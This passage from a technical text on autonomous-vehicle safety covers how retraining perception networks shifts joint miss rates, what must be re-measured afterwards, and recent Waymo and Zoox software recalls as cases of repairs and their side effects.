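Suppose the team collects new recordings and retrains both networks, and the miss rate of each under B falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The table below shows how the joint misses per million encounters change, assuming the two networks' misses are independent within each condition. The middle column shows the result of retraining only the camera network.

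| Condition | Before | Camera network retrained | Both retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary encounters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, wheeled object at night | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| C, unlisted conditions | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| All encounters | 351 | 261 | 252 |

The team has made joint misses under B a hundred times rarer, but total joint misses have fallen by only 28%. C now accounts for 99% of those that remain, and further work on B can remove at most one more per million. Retraining only one network is enough to avoid 90 of the 99 misses eliminated so far, and it leaves the evidence for the other network intact, which may be a good reason to stop there.

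The figure of 1 under B also assumes that the two networks make errors independently. If both networks now miss 1% of these people but always miss the same ones, B contributes 100 per million and the total is 351 again. On the same pessimistic assumption, the total was 1,251 before retraining, so the vehicle has still improved. The reviewer should check that the team uses the same assumption before and after, since a change of assumption could look like an improvement. Retraining both networks on the same new crossings may make their remaining errors more alike.

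### Why a repair can cause damage elsewhere

A programmer who corrects one rule in a conventional program can often show which other functions use it. A neural network can't be separated into functions like this, because the same weights help determine its output for many kinds of input. Training adjusts these weights to reduce the average error over the whole training set, so it can change answers that were already correct. For example, Dong and colleagues trained a traffic sign network to resist small disturbances, which lowered its average precision.

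An average can easily hide this kind of damage. Suppose the retrained networks each miss 10% of people in some other 1% of encounters that used to be ordinary, such as people carrying large boxes by day. That adds about 100 joint misses per million, which cancels the gain from closing B. The average miss rate in ordinary encounters rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%, so a test of 1,000 such encounters would produce about two misses instead of one, a difference nobody would notice.

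After retraining the camera network, the analyst does not have to repeat the whole analysis, but a good deal of it is out of date:

| Part of the analysis | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures of A, B and C | Keep | They depend on the streets, not on the network |
| Camera miss rates under A and every known gap | Measure again | The weights have changed for all inputs |
| Lidar miss rates | Keep | The lidar network is the same |
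| Joint misses | Measure again | The two networks may now overlap differently |
| Allowance for C | Run the random sample through the new network | The old result applied to the old network |
| Tree for ghost braking | Measure false reports again | The network may now report an unattended pram as a person |
| Braking software | Test with the new outputs | Reports may arrive later or change class more often |
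| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Set its threshold again | It may use the network's internal representation |
| Brakes, wiring and sensors | Keep | Retraining does not affect them |

If the team has kept the raw sensor data, it can replay earlier encounters through the new network without driving again. Replay shows whether the network would have detected the person, but not how the person would have reacted if the vehicle had behaved differently. The recordings also become less useful as tests with repeated use, because developers who see the results of every version gradually adapt the network to those recordings.

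### The school-bus recall

US recall filings show what has happened after repairs to real fleets. The best documented case began with a software update. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, dated 10 December 2025, Waymo reports that software in 3,067 vehicles could make them drive on while a school bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo's cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that was correctly waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car moved off. The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the problem and no collisions. It updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November.

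The filing does not establish that missing training data caused the problem. The cause field is blank, and Waymo's description does not mention training data. It describes a change in one part of the software that disrupted another, unaltered part. In a fault tree, this failure belongs in the branch where the vehicle has the information it needs but does not act on it properly.

Incidents continued after the update. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished the update. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the query opened on 6 November, and adds that Waymo says it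 has received no citations since March.

NHTSA has not concluded that the remedy failed, and the count alone would not justify that conclusion. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while incidents after the update had much longer to accumulate. In a hypothetical case with 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 40 in the ten months after it, two thirds would come after the update even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 4. The incidents after the update do show that it did not eliminate the behaviour.

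The later incidents may also have other causes. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause of a series of incidents in Austin, including those on 12 and 14 January 2026. Koopman blames one incident that month on a remote assistant's mistake, which retraining a network would not correct.

### Closed lanes, hand signals and smoke

The second series concerns freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA received the original version on 17 June and an amended one on 2 July. The sequence of repairs is as instructive as the defect:

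- In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began a software update on 16 June and resumed freeway trips from 25 June.
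- Between 1 October and 6 November, there were eight more incidents in closed lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes.
- On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes closed for construction.

California then barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways. Within days, on 19 November, the company filed two recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Each covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall concerns the closed lanes, and its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand,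 which Waymo had already addressed with an update. Rivers mentions no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

A data gap could be part of the explanation. In the June filing, Waymo attributes the behaviour to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". More images of unusual cone layouts might help with recognition, but they would not correct wrong priorities. The field for the cause is blank again, and Waymo does not say which explanation applies to which event. The reports on the two November recalls also do not establish that training data were missing, although an officer's gestures are an obvious example of something the data might cover thinly.

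The same caution applies to a software recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose vehicles may be confused by smoke. Campbell (2026) reported the recall on 17 July in *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*. A gap in the training data is plausible, because the vehicles that record the data seldom encounter smoke. But smoke, like fog, also hides part of the scene, and more training data would not fix that.

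### One model in every vehicle

In both the school-bus filing and the June filing, Waymo estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect. This is normal for software, because every car runs a copy of the same network. A second car of the same model therefore adds no safeguard against gaps in the network's training data.

A fleet encounters rare conditions often, and its cars respond to them in the same way. If a dangerous condition occurs once in 10 million miles and each car drives 100 miles a day, a single car would encounter it about once every 274 years, but a fleet of 4,000 would every 25 days. Failures can also come in groups, as when seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May.

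Shared software also means that one well-investigated incident can reveal a gap in every car, and one update can repair them all. But an update can spread a new defect just as widely, as the August 2025 release did. Manufacturers can limit the damage by installing an update in a small part of the fleet first and deciding beforehand which results would make them withdraw it.

### Testing the repair

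The test that revealed a gap is a poor test of the repair, because the developers have usually trained on similar scenes by then. For the retrained camera network, the team could proceed as follows:

1. Before retraining, set the target and the number of crossings. For a limit of 1% under B, that is again 299 independent crossings without a miss.
2. Stage the crossings with people, objects and places that do not appear in the new training data, and include near relatives of the condition, such as a child pushing a scooter.
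3. Run the old and new networks on the same recordings of other conditions and list every person whom only the new one misses. Two networks that each miss 10 people in 10,000 have the same average even if they miss entirely different people.
4. Test the whole vehicle, since an unchanged feature may respond badly to the new outputs.
5. In service, record how often the vehicles meet the condition as well as how often they fail in it.

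The last step lets engineers compare rates before and after an update. For example, they can't tell how much Waymo's cars improved from the number of incidents without also counting the school buses the cars met in each period.

If failures continue, the team should check which cut set they belong to before collecting more images, because further retraining will not fix braking software that discards a correct report.
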